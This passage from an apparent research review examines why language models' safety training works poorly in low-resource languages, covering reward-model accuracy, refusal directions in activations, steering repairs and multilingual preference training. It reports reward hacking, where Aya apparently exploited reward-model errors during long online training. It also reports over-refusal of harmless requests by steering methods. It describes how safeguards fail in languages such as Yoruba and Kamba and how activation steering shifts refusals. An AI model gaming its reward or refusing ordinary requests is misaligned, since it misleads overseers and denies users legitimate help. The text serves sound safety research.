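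They first confirmed that the gap existed. GPT-4's harmful rate, the share of relevant replies that were harmful, was 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in low-resource ones. Relevant replies made up at least 98% of all replies in the high-resource languages and 65% to 82% in the low-resource ones.

The training experiment used the base version of Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, before any chat or safety training. The feedback came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The team used Meta's NLLB translation model to translate it from English into Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and into five languages they counted as low-resource: Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Halh Mongolian and Kamba, a language of Kenya.

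The team fine-tuned Llama on the good answers in all ten languages at once. They then trained a reward model on the translated pairs and used it for RLHF on the fine-tuned model. For comparison, they also tested Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained far more extensively, on data it didn't break down by language. To score the replies, they translated them into English and had GPT-4 label them.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Relevant replies, high-resource | Relevant replies, low-resource |
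|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Fine-tuned on translated answers | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| The same, followed by RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and by 9.8 in the low-resource ones. After RLHF, the total reduction was only 11.4 points in the high-resource languages and 2.4 in the low-resource ones. Meta's version lowered the rate by 41.8 and 23.4 points, respectively. Shen and colleagues list larger reductions for the high-resource languages (23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points), apparently because they subtracted the high-resource rates after training from the low-resource starting rate of 80.4%.

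RLHF thus undid some of the progress from fine-tuning in both groups. One possible explanation is the reward model, which picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. Random guessing would score 50%. An additional training technique for the reward model raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%. A chat model trained with such a reward model therefore gets feedback that is no better than chance in languages like Igbo or Kamba.

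The team also fine-tuned on one language at a time. Using only English answers halved the rate of harmful responses in English, from 86% to 43%, but left the average for low-resource languages at 81.6%, slightly higher than before. Using only Kamba answers did not help even in Kamba, where the rate went from 74% to 75%.

### What the experiment says about pretraining

The base model's harmfulness differed by only 3 points between the two groups of languages. The difference grew to 13 points after fine-tuning, even though every language had received the same examples, so unequal amounts of feedback can't explain the increase. Shen and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the bottleneck, because a model pretrained on little Kamba text can't learn much from feedback in Kamba. Lemofouet and colleagues cite this experiment among the evidence that pretraining coverage is the main obstacle, though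 they also list the shortage of native-language preference data as a cause.

The evidence that pretraining explains the gap is weaker than the evidence against a simple shortage of feedback. Shen and colleagues tested the pretraining explanation by repeating the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama's in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra text did not narrow the gap.

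Another problem is that nobody checked the translated feedback in Kamba. A small translation model may well have turned the good and bad answers into similar nonsense, so poor feedback could still explain the failure in Kamba, even if each language received the same amount.

Results for individual languages don't divide neatly by group either. Fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in Hausa, from 89% to 69%, but by only 8 points in French. These rates are unstable because they leave out irrelevant replies, which made up about three quarters of the base model's output in the low-resource languages. In Igbo, only 18% of the base model's replies counted. The experiment also used only one small model, now three years old, and no human checked GPT-4's labels. The experiment is good evidence that machine-translating English feedback isn't enough, but only suggestive evidence about what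 would be.

### How well reward models judge other languages

The chance-level accuracy came from one reward model that the team had trained itself. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested about 25 existing reward models in 23 languages. They used Google Translate to translate about 2,900 pairs of answers from an English test into every language, then removed pairs that translated badly. Each pair has a known better answer, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it prefers that answer.

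Some were scoring models of the kind used in RLHF, and others were language models used as judges. The rest were chat models trained with DPO, which implicitly score an answer by how much more likely the training made it.

| Model | Kind | Average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 83.5% | French, 85.2% | Persian, 81.9% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Scoring model | 76.2% | Spanish, 79.8% | Hebrew, 64.0% |
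| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Scoring model | 70.5% | Portuguese, 75.5% | Greek, 60.5% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO | 68.1% | German, 73.6% | Persian, 57.5% |

Model judges lost 3 points on average between English and the other languages, while the two other kinds lost more than 8. Gemma 2 9B, used as a judge, had nearly the same average as URM Llama but scored 11 points higher in Hebrew, at 75.0%. The scoring models that RLHF usually relies on are among those whose scores fell most outside English.

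The losses also varied by subject. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 6 points on safety and on general chat but by only 2 on reasoning, where an answer is more often plainly right or wrong. Gureja and colleagues found higher accuracy in languages with more data. Switching from NLLB to Google Translate, which produced better translations, raised scores by 1 to 3 points, so part of the measured loss comes from the translations rather than the reward models.

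All 23 languages have more text available than Yoruba, Swahili or Khmer. The test shows that reward models perform worse even in languages such as Greek and Persian, but it does not measure how well they work in the languages where safeguards fail most. Gureja and colleagues also caution that a reward model's accuracy may not predict the quality of the chat model trained with it.

In *CroCo* (2026), two newer models, a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3 and a larger Qwen3.6 model used as a judge, outperformed the 2024 results across the same 23 languages. However, a higher average doesn't show whether the loss relative to English has shrunk.

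Adding preference data in the target language may not close the gaps. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that reward models trained on English pairs generally beat those trained on pairs machine-translated into the target language. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that translating answers into English before scoring them made the scores unreliable.

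### English dialects and American opinions

Feedback can also favour some speakers of a language over others. Ryan and colleagues studied nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at successive stages of training. In one test, a model had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which one player gives hints about it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

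Before any chat training, the models guessed correctly 5% to 8% of the time in all three dialects. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral then raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across the models, the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.1. Preference training afterwards changed little, so most of the imbalance came from the example answers used in fine-tuning, and a remedy aimed only at preference data would not have addressed it.

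The test can't prove that the models were equally good at the dialects before fine-tuning. They could barely play the game in any dialect then, so a gap might not have shown up. By teaching them the game, fine-tuning may have revealed an existing advantage in American English.

In other languages, the same chat training mostly helped. Reading comprehension improved in most of nine languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and never became significantly worse. On a second test, which required finding the answer to a question in a passage, Tülu improved in most languages while Zephyr became significantly worse in six of the nine. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the 13% of Tülu's examples that weren't in English. The Bengali results fit that explanation, since Tülu's data contained very little Bengali and all four finished chat models got worse on this test in Bengali. However, the study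 compared models that other people had built, so training differences other than language could also have contributed.

Chat training also shifted the opinions that models express. Ryan and colleagues gave models 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and compared the models' answers with each country's. The base version of Llama 2 was slightly closer to Nigerians than to Americans, by 2.5 points, while Llama 2 Chat was closer to Americans by 3.5 points. All the training procedures they tested moved models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

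A reward model can have such a bias without passing it on to the chat model it trains. Starling, a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences, ranked countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls (a correlation of 0.85 with the 2023 poll). Yet the rankings of the chat model trained with it hardly matched Starling's and stayed close to those of its base model. The chat model's training probably included few questions of this kind, so the reward model had little chance to change its answers to them.

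### Three causes and how to tell them apart

When feedback is mostly in English, a model can perform worse in another language because it received no feedback in that language or because the feedback reflects the preferences of people who don't speak it. A model that knows the language poorly can fail in similar ways even when the feedback is sound. Each cause would still lead to different test results in a language such as Khmer.

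| Cause | Neutral questions in Khmer | Effect of adding comparisons by Khmer speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | The model understands them | Large improvement, even on new requests |
| Preferences of English-speaking annotators | The model understands them | Answers shift towards what Khmer speakers prefer |
| Weak knowledge of Khmer | The model misunderstands many of them | Little improvement until the model has read more Khmer |

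When a model understands harmful requests in a language but answers them anyway, the most likely cause is a lack of feedback in that language. GPT-4o Mini did this in Yoruba in the study by Anyanwu and colleagues. But a lack of feedback can't explain why Grok was least safe in English, the language with the most feedback.

A tester could check for the influence of English-speaking annotators by having them and Khmer speakers compare the same carefully translated answers. If the reward model's preferences match the English speakers' wherever the groups differ, more comparisons from the same annotators will only reinforce the problem. Differences between the groups should be judged against disagreement within each group, since InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of pairs. Gureja and colleagues found similar differences when native speakers checked their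 test in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. Most disagreements with the English labels arose where a speaker chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as mistakes and corrected the labels after talking to the speakers. That may well have been right, but a test that resolves such cases in favour of the English label can't reveal a real difference in preferences.

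A model that knows a language poorly also struggles with harmless text in it. Qwen3 misunderstood most of the Yoruba requests in the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, and feedback on refusals is unlikely to help a model that can't tell what it should refuse. A model that does understand a request may still fail to recognize the harm or fail to act on it, and telling these two failures apart calls for examining the model's internal signals.

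A training experiment could separate the causes more reliably than any test of finished models. A developer would make four versions of one base model: one unchanged, one trained on much more Khmer text, one trained on comparisons written and judged by Khmer speakers, and one trained on both. If the comparisons work equally well with and without the extra text, the model lacked feedback. If they work only with the extra text, the obstacle was the model's limited knowledge of Khmer. A fifth version, trained on bilingual Americans' judgments of the same Khmer answers, would show how much the choice of annotators matters. The developer would need to test each version on both harmless and harmful requests.

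Shen and colleagues ran parts of this experiment, but they used machine-translated comparisons instead of native ones, and their extra text did not narrow the gap. For languages such as Kamba, the extra text would have to come before the native comparisons, because a reward model that can't process the answers will score close to 50% whoever the annotators are.

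## Whether models miss the harm or fail to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, may have misunderstood the request, understood it but missed the harm, or registered the harm and answered anyway. The answer doesn't show which of these happened, and developers need to know because the remedies differ. A model that can't tell harmful Sinhala requests from harmless ones may need a lot more Sinhala text to learn the difference. A model that can tell them apart but doesn't refuse may need only a small adjustment, and a few dozen examples might be enough.

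*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested comprehension by asking models to summarise each request in English. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, correctly stated the goal of 99.2% of the harmful requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The other models were correct on 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the small models' harmful answers. On requests they understood, such answers were about as common in the lower-resource languages (71.0%) as in English (67.9%). On requests they misunderstood, the rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% for the same requests in English, so misunderstanding made the models look safer. The test can't show whether a model recognises the harm in the requests it understands.

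### Finding a harmfulness direction

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 3,584 activations per token. To find a harmfulness direction, researchers run many harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, when the model has read the whole prompt. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other:

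*v* = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is a group's average, and dividing by the length of the difference gives *v* a length of 1. The score for a new prompt with activations *h* is *h* · *v*, its projection onto the direction, calculated by multiplying each activation by the matching number in *v* and adding the results.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with the made-up averages in the table. The English averages differ by (3, 4), a vector of length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8).

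| Prompts | Average activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, English | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmful, English | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmless, Sinhala | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Harmful, Sinhala | (1.5, 3) | 3.3 |

A threshold of 3.9, halfway between the scores for harmful and harmless English prompts, separates those two groups well. But it would classify the average harmful Sinhala prompt as harmless, even though that prompt scores far above the harmless Sinhala ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.85 for Sinhala would fix this without retraining the model. If both Sinhala groups had scored about 0.4, no threshold would separate them.

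A high score shows that information about harm is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models can encode the harm in an English request and still answer it. In three open models, they compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the end of the full input, a few formatting tokens later. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for harmful requests it refused. By the end of the input, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered.

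Zhao and colleagues also asked the models whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, could cause harm. The answer tended to change from no to yes when they pushed the models' activations along the harmfulness direction. Pushing the activations along a separate refusal direction made the models refuse ordinary requests but did not tend to change the answer. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, at least in English.

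### Separation and lower scores in low-resource languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated refusal directions in 14 languages, again by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. The directions were roughly parallel. Adding the English direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

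Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which formed clearer clusters in English than in other languages. Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation well. On a measure of clustering where higher is better, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, but it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. They suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts formed a compact cluster, which raised the score without separating them well from the harmless ones.

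Aziz and colleagues tested more directly how well activations separate harmful from harmless prompts in the three small models whose refusals they had measured. They calculated one direction from ten high-resource languages together and used it to score prompts in the other languages. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 even in the worst case. Several languages combined a high AUC with a low refusal rate, so the models often answered harmful requests that their activations distinguished from harmless ones.

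Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, as in the invented Sinhala example. When the researchers added the direction to the activations, the models refused more harmful requests, though not all of them. Low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones. The increase in refusals is evidence that the direction affects refusals and isn't just correlated with them.

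Aziz and colleagues describe these failures as cases where the model represents the harm but does not act on it. The lower scores can be read differently, because they come from the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about refusal. A low score there may reflect the absence of a refusal rather than what caused it. Taking the same measurements at the end of the user's request would show whether the signal for harm is already weak before the model settles on a response.

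### A repair with 64 examples

If harmful prompts score too low in Sinhala, a developer can set a separate threshold for Sinhala. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier that works this way. It scores a prompt on ten directions derived from the high-resource languages, instead of one, then combines the scores into a single number and compares that number with a threshold. They trained it on high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.

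If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method adds some of the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which makes a refusal more likely. If the classifier labels the prompt harmless, the method makes a refusal less likely. The method works without retraining the model, slows it by at most about 2%, and hardly changes its scores on a general knowledge exam.

The table shows average refusal selectivity in the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

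| Model | Unchanged | Repair without target-language examples | Repair with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma got most of the benefit of calibration without any examples in the target language. Llama got worse without such examples and improved by about 15 points with them. Calibrating Gemma for one low-resource language worked almost as well for the others, but much less well when done with Llama. So developers can't assume that a threshold set for one language or model will suit another.

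With the 64 examples, the repair raised average selectivity across the three models from about 34 points to 54.5. With the same data, two existing methods that also adjust activations did not improve it. CAST left selectivity almost unchanged at 33.6, and AdaSteer lowered it to 6.8 by refusing 52.8% of harmless requests. AdaSteer averaged about 29 points with the training data its developers released, so its 6.8 partly reflects how poorly it adapted to the data used here. The repair's gain of about 20 points over the unchanged models is therefore a better measure of its effect than its lead over AdaSteer.

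The repair also makes the models refuse more harmless requests. In Sinhala, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 41.4% to 74.7% on harmful requests, but also from 11.6% to 25.6% on harmless ones. Gemma did better, with its refusal rate rising from 67.0% to 90.2% on harmful requests and from 5.8% to 8.0% on harmless ones.

The models also differed in why they still failed to refuse some harmful requests after the repair.

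| Model | Classifier labelled the request harmless | Classifier labelled it harmful, but the model didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |

A better classifier could prevent nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures but only about a third of Qwen's. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful requests, but 52.1% of all harmful requests were correctly labelled and still not refused. Some of these failures may have little to do with safety, since the judge counted garbled replies as non-refusals. A model that can barely write Amharic may be unable to produce a recognisable refusal, even when the internal signal is strong.

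The repair also worked on requests that didn't come from Google Translate. On harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian and related regional languages, refusal rates rose from 6–16% to 60–89%, depending on the model. That test had no matching harmless requests, so it can't show how well the models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

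A direction can separate two sets of prompts without tracking harm. The everyday instructions that Aziz and colleagues used as harmless prompts differ from the harmful prompts in topic and wording as well as harmfulness. A model that associates a Sinhala word with weapons could score the two sets differently even if it can't tell a history question from a request for help with an attack.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful and harmful prompts that resemble them. They trained a simple classifier on a model's activations for the English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. They repeated this with ordinary harmful prompts and everyday harmless instructions. The table shows the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B.

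| Language | Everyday harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The near-perfect separation that Aziz and colleagues reported appears even in Amharic with everyday prompts, but it drops to barely better than guessing with the harder prompts. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself gets worse in low-resource languages.

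Translation is the main weakness of this evidence. Some harmless XSTest prompts depend on English double meanings, like that of "kill" in the question about the lights. If a small translation model picks the Telugu word for killing a person, the prompt is no longer clearly harmless, and a low AUC would reflect the translation rather than the model. Balani and Panda checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing the result with the original. The Telugu translations scored as well as the Arabic and Vietnamese ones, although the AUC fell far less in those two languages. But this check can miss the error, because the Telugu word for killing a person would also translate back to "kill".

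They also describe the 200 harmful prompts as safe requests, which is probably a slip, since these are the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The harmful prompts also differ between the two conditions, so the harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop.

Even so, the results show that a high AUC on easy prompts is limited evidence. It suggests that a model detects the topic of a blatantly harmful request, which may be enough for it to learn to refuse, but not that the model can tell a parent's question about dangerous cleaning products from a poisoner's. The evidence for the repair is limited in the same way. The repaired models refused 12.7% of harmless requests on average, but these were everyday instructions, and the rate could be much higher for harmless requests on sensitive topics.

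### The English signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline, and wrote a second version of each question in more natural local wording. For each model and language, the researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones and compared this difference, *r*, with the English one:

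retained component = 100% × (*r*_English · *r*_language) ÷ (*r*_English · *r*_English)

This is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts in a language, divided by the same gap in English. In the invented example, the gap is 5.0 in English and 2.9 in Sinhala, so Sinhala retains 58% of the English gap. A negative result means that harmless prompts score higher on average than harmful ones. The table gives the results for the corrected translations.

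| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve results are below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is Llama in Swahili, and native speakers also judged Llama's refusals better in Swahili than in the other three languages. Local wording changed the results by about three points at most, so unfamiliar phrasing in the translations can't explain the weak signal.

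The AUC can be high even when the retained component is small, because it depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, not on the size of the gap between their averages relative to English. If the gap in Sinhala were 0.5 instead of 2.9, the retained component would be 10%, but nearly every harmful prompt would still outscore every harmless one if individual prompts varied by only 0.1 around their group's average.

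The negative results are harder to reconcile. Oppong and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues both examined Amharic and Swahili in the same versions of Llama and Qwen. Three of the four combinations of language and model had a negative retained component, but none had an AUC near or below 0.5. The experiments must therefore have differed in more than the final calculation.

| | Aziz and colleagues | Balani and Panda | Oppong and colleagues |
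|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction or classifier | Ten high-resource languages | English | English |
| Harmless prompts | Same everyday instructions in every language | Same prompts in every language, resembling harmful ones | Different collections for different languages |
| Layer | Chosen for each model | Chosen for each model and prompt set | 16 in all three models |
| Measure | AUC | AUC | Gap relative to English |
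| Low-resource result | Far above 0.5 | 0.55 to 0.80 | Below 10% in 11 of 12 cases |

The conflict most likely comes from the choice of harmless prompts. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless English prompts from one collection, their Swahili and Hausa ones from another, and their Twi ones from translated English–Twi text. The difference between harmful and harmless Swahili prompts therefore includes any mismatch in topic, length and style between the two Swahili sources, and the English difference includes a different set of mismatches. The two differences could point in unrelated directions even if the model represented harm identically in both languages. Some of the Do-Not-Answer questions are also mild, such as whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation, and may produce a weaker signal than blatantly harmful requests.

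Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the requests but don't connect them to their safeguards. In one of their examples, Mistral replied in Swahili and complied with a harmful request, but they note that it had only a limited understanding of the request. They describe their evidence as correlational because they measured activations without changing them. The evidence raises serious doubt that safety training in English carries over to these languages, but it doesn't show where the failure occurs. Repeating the measurements with the same harmless questions in every language would be a much stronger test.

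### Differences among low-resource languages

Measuring at one fixed layer could also miss a signal. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the work of Wang and colleagues to Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, using Qwen2.5-14B. At layer 30, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one. The two were most alike around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction best matched the English one around layers 20 to 25. A measurement at layer 30 alone would have missed this. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the weak results for Llama, where Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues used layer 10. It is less likely to explain those for Qwen, where they used layers 16 and 15, respectively.

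Ivanova also added the English refusal direction to the model's activations in each language. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests before and after this change, and how well harmful and harmless prompts clustered before it.

| Language | Clustering | Not refused before | Not refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
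| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

English scored 0.356 for clustering. Belarusian has a clearer signal than Tajik or Bashkir, and strengthening the model's response to that signal produced refusals almost every time. The same change prevented only about half of the failures in Tajik and Bashkir. Directions calculated from Tajik or Bashkir prompts did not reliably affect refusals in any language, including the one they came from.

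These results come from one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, not as a native speaker. The Bashkir translations are the least certain, and errors in them may explain some of the poor clustering. Still, a developer could use such a test to choose a remedy. For a language like Belarusian, a calibrated adjustment may be enough. For Tajik or Bashkir, the developer should first check the translations and whether the model can write a clear refusal, and then expect to have to train the model further in that language.

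## Training helpfulness with preferences in many languages

Developers already use preference training to make a model's English answers more helpful, so an obvious remedy for poor answers in Turkish or Swahili is to do the same in those languages. They have to decide where the prompts come from, who writes and who ranks the answers, how many languages to include and which training method to use. Starting from English is the cheapest option at almost every step.

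### Prompts, answers and rankings

A developer can get prompts in many languages by machine-translating an English collection. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, and translated them into 22 languages. They note that ShareGPT over-represents Western users. Even if translated well, the prompts are unlikely to include a Turkish user's questions about Turkish schools or taxes.

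The answers can also be translated from another language or written by a model directly in each language. Okapi, a 2023 project in 26 languages, had its models write the answers but translated them into English so that ChatGPT could rank them. Dang and colleagues report that multilingual models with no preference training later outperformed Okapi's models, and they suspect that Okapi's heavy use of translation was the reason. Ranking translated answers is risky. When *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* scored answers in four European languages after translating them, the scores matched GPT-4o's choices for only 46% to 48% of pairs, no better than guessing.

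Licences restrict which models can be used to generate the answers. Cohere's terms forbid customers from training models on its models' output, and Dang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, needed an exception.

People, a reward model or a model judge can rank the responses. Dang and colleagues used a Cohere reward model, which agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of pairs on average across 23 languages and on 84.4% in Turkish. Both models could be wrong about what Turkish speakers prefer, so this agreement measures consistency more than quality.

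### Offline and online training

DPO is an offline method, meaning that it trains the model on pairs of answers that exist before training starts. For a prompt *x* with a better answer *y*₊ and a worse answer *y*₋, training lowers

loss = −log σ(β log(π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)) − β log(π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)))

As in RLHF, π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The formula is the reward-model loss from earlier, with the implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), in place of the reward model's score. The implicit reward is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

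The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so very different changes in those rewards can lower it by the same amount. In the table, β is 0.5.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 0.69 |
| Twice as likely | Half as likely | 0.41 |
| No change | A quarter as likely | 0.41 |
| Half as likely | An eighth as likely | 0.41 |

In the last row, the model has become less likely to give the good answer, yet the loss is as low as in the second row. This matters most in a language that the model writes badly, because learning what to avoid won't teach it to write good sentences. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, saw something like the third row when they trained Llama 3 8B. DPO widened the margin between better and worse answers but left the probability of the better ones largely unchanged. A common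 remedy is to add a term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the better answer.

RLHF is an online method because the reward model scores new answers that the model writes as it learns. Dang and colleagues used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each answer's score with the average score of the model's other answers to the same prompt. They had the model write two answers to each prompt. If the reward model gives them 0.8 and 0.3, the first scores 0.5 higher, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely, in proportion to that difference.

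Online training corrects mistakes the model is making now, while DPO may train the model on mistakes that only another model makes. But online training needs more computing power and depends on the reward model being right about answers that nobody has checked.

### The Aya 23 experiments

Dang and colleagues compared the two methods on Aya 23 8B, the Cohere model that Dahir later tested in Somali. Cohere had fine-tuned it on example answers in 23 languages but had given it no preference training, so any change would come from the experiment.

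Two larger Cohere models answered every prompt. Command, which was good mainly at English, answered in English, and software translated its answer into the other languages. Command R+, a multilingual model, answered directly in each language. The reward model ranked 91% of the translated answers below the direct ones. A model trained on these pairs with DPO therefore learns, among other things, to avoid wording typical of translations.

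This is a clever use of translations, but Command was also the weaker model in most of these languages, so the reward model may have preferred Command R+'s answers for their content as well as their wording. Online training used only the prompts, and Aya wrote its own answers, so the translated answers can't explain the results of that training.

The researchers made four sets of training prompts. The first had 50,000 prompts in English. The second had 10,000 each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. The third spread 50,000 prompts over all 23 languages, or about 2,200 per language, and the fourth had 10,000 in each of the 23, or 230,000 in total. The table shows how often the trained model beat or lost to the original Aya 23 8B, averaged over all 23 languages.

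| Training prompts | DPO: won | DPO: lost | Online: won | Online: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 | 43.3% | 40.6% | 46.4% | 38.9% |
| 5 languages, 50,000 | 43.8% | 39.1% | 54.4% | 35.8% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 47.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 50.2% | 39.0% | 53.4% | 37.0% |

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, could declare ties. English-only DPO won 43.3% of the comparisons, lost 40.6% and tied 16.1%, a net gain of 2.7 points despite a win rate below 50%. The test had 200 questions per language, for 4,600 comparisons in total. Even if these were all independent, the margin of error on the net gain would be about 2.7 points, so the gain is barely distinguishable from zero. Online training on five languages had a net gain of 18.6 points, which is clearly a real improvement by this judge's ratings.

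The win rates usually quoted, 54.4% for online training and 43.8% for DPO, come from the five-language runs, where DPO did poorly. With 230,000 prompts, DPO's win rate was 50.2%. The best online run leads the best DPO run by 7.4 points in net gain, compared with 13.9 points in the five-language runs, though it used less than a quarter as many prompts.

### Transfer to languages outside the training set

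Preference training also helped in languages that had no training prompts. After online training in English alone, the model won 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3%. After training in five languages, it won 54.9% in the remaining 18 and lost 35.5%. These averages cover slightly different sets of languages, but that probably matters little, because DPO's win rate was nearly the same in both sets (42.9% and 43.3%).

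The results suggest that a developer with a fixed budget would do better to train on a few varied languages than on English alone. Going from 5 to 23 languages made no clear difference to online training on general questions, but it raised the win rate on a separate test of summarising news articles from 65.1% to 70.7%. DPO kept improving as the researchers added languages and prompts.

More data can also harm performance. In the online run with 230,000 prompts, the model got much worse after half a pass through the data, and the figures in the table come from before the decline. Dang and colleagues suspect that Aya had begun to exploit errors in the reward model, which had more chances to be wrong with so many prompts and languages. A developer who trains this way should save the model often and have speakers of several languages read its answers during training, because the reward model's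 scores may keep rising while the answers get worse.

Preference training barely changed how much the model knew. On a translated version of MMLU, Aya scored 48.2% before training, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after online training. Its score on mathematics problems fell slightly, from 36.6% to 36.1% after DPO and 35.1% after online training. The gains came from how Aya answered open questions rather than from new facts, so correcting the wrong facts it gives a Turkish speaker requires a different method.

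The test resembled the training in ways that may have inflated the results. Its questions were also translated from English, with human corrections in only five languages (Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish), and its compilers had left out questions tied to a particular culture or place. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also preferred much the same answers as the reward model used in training. The win rates therefore show that Aya got better at answering translated English questions in a way that GPT-4 Turbo prefers. Turkish speakers probably, but not certainly, want the same kind of answers.

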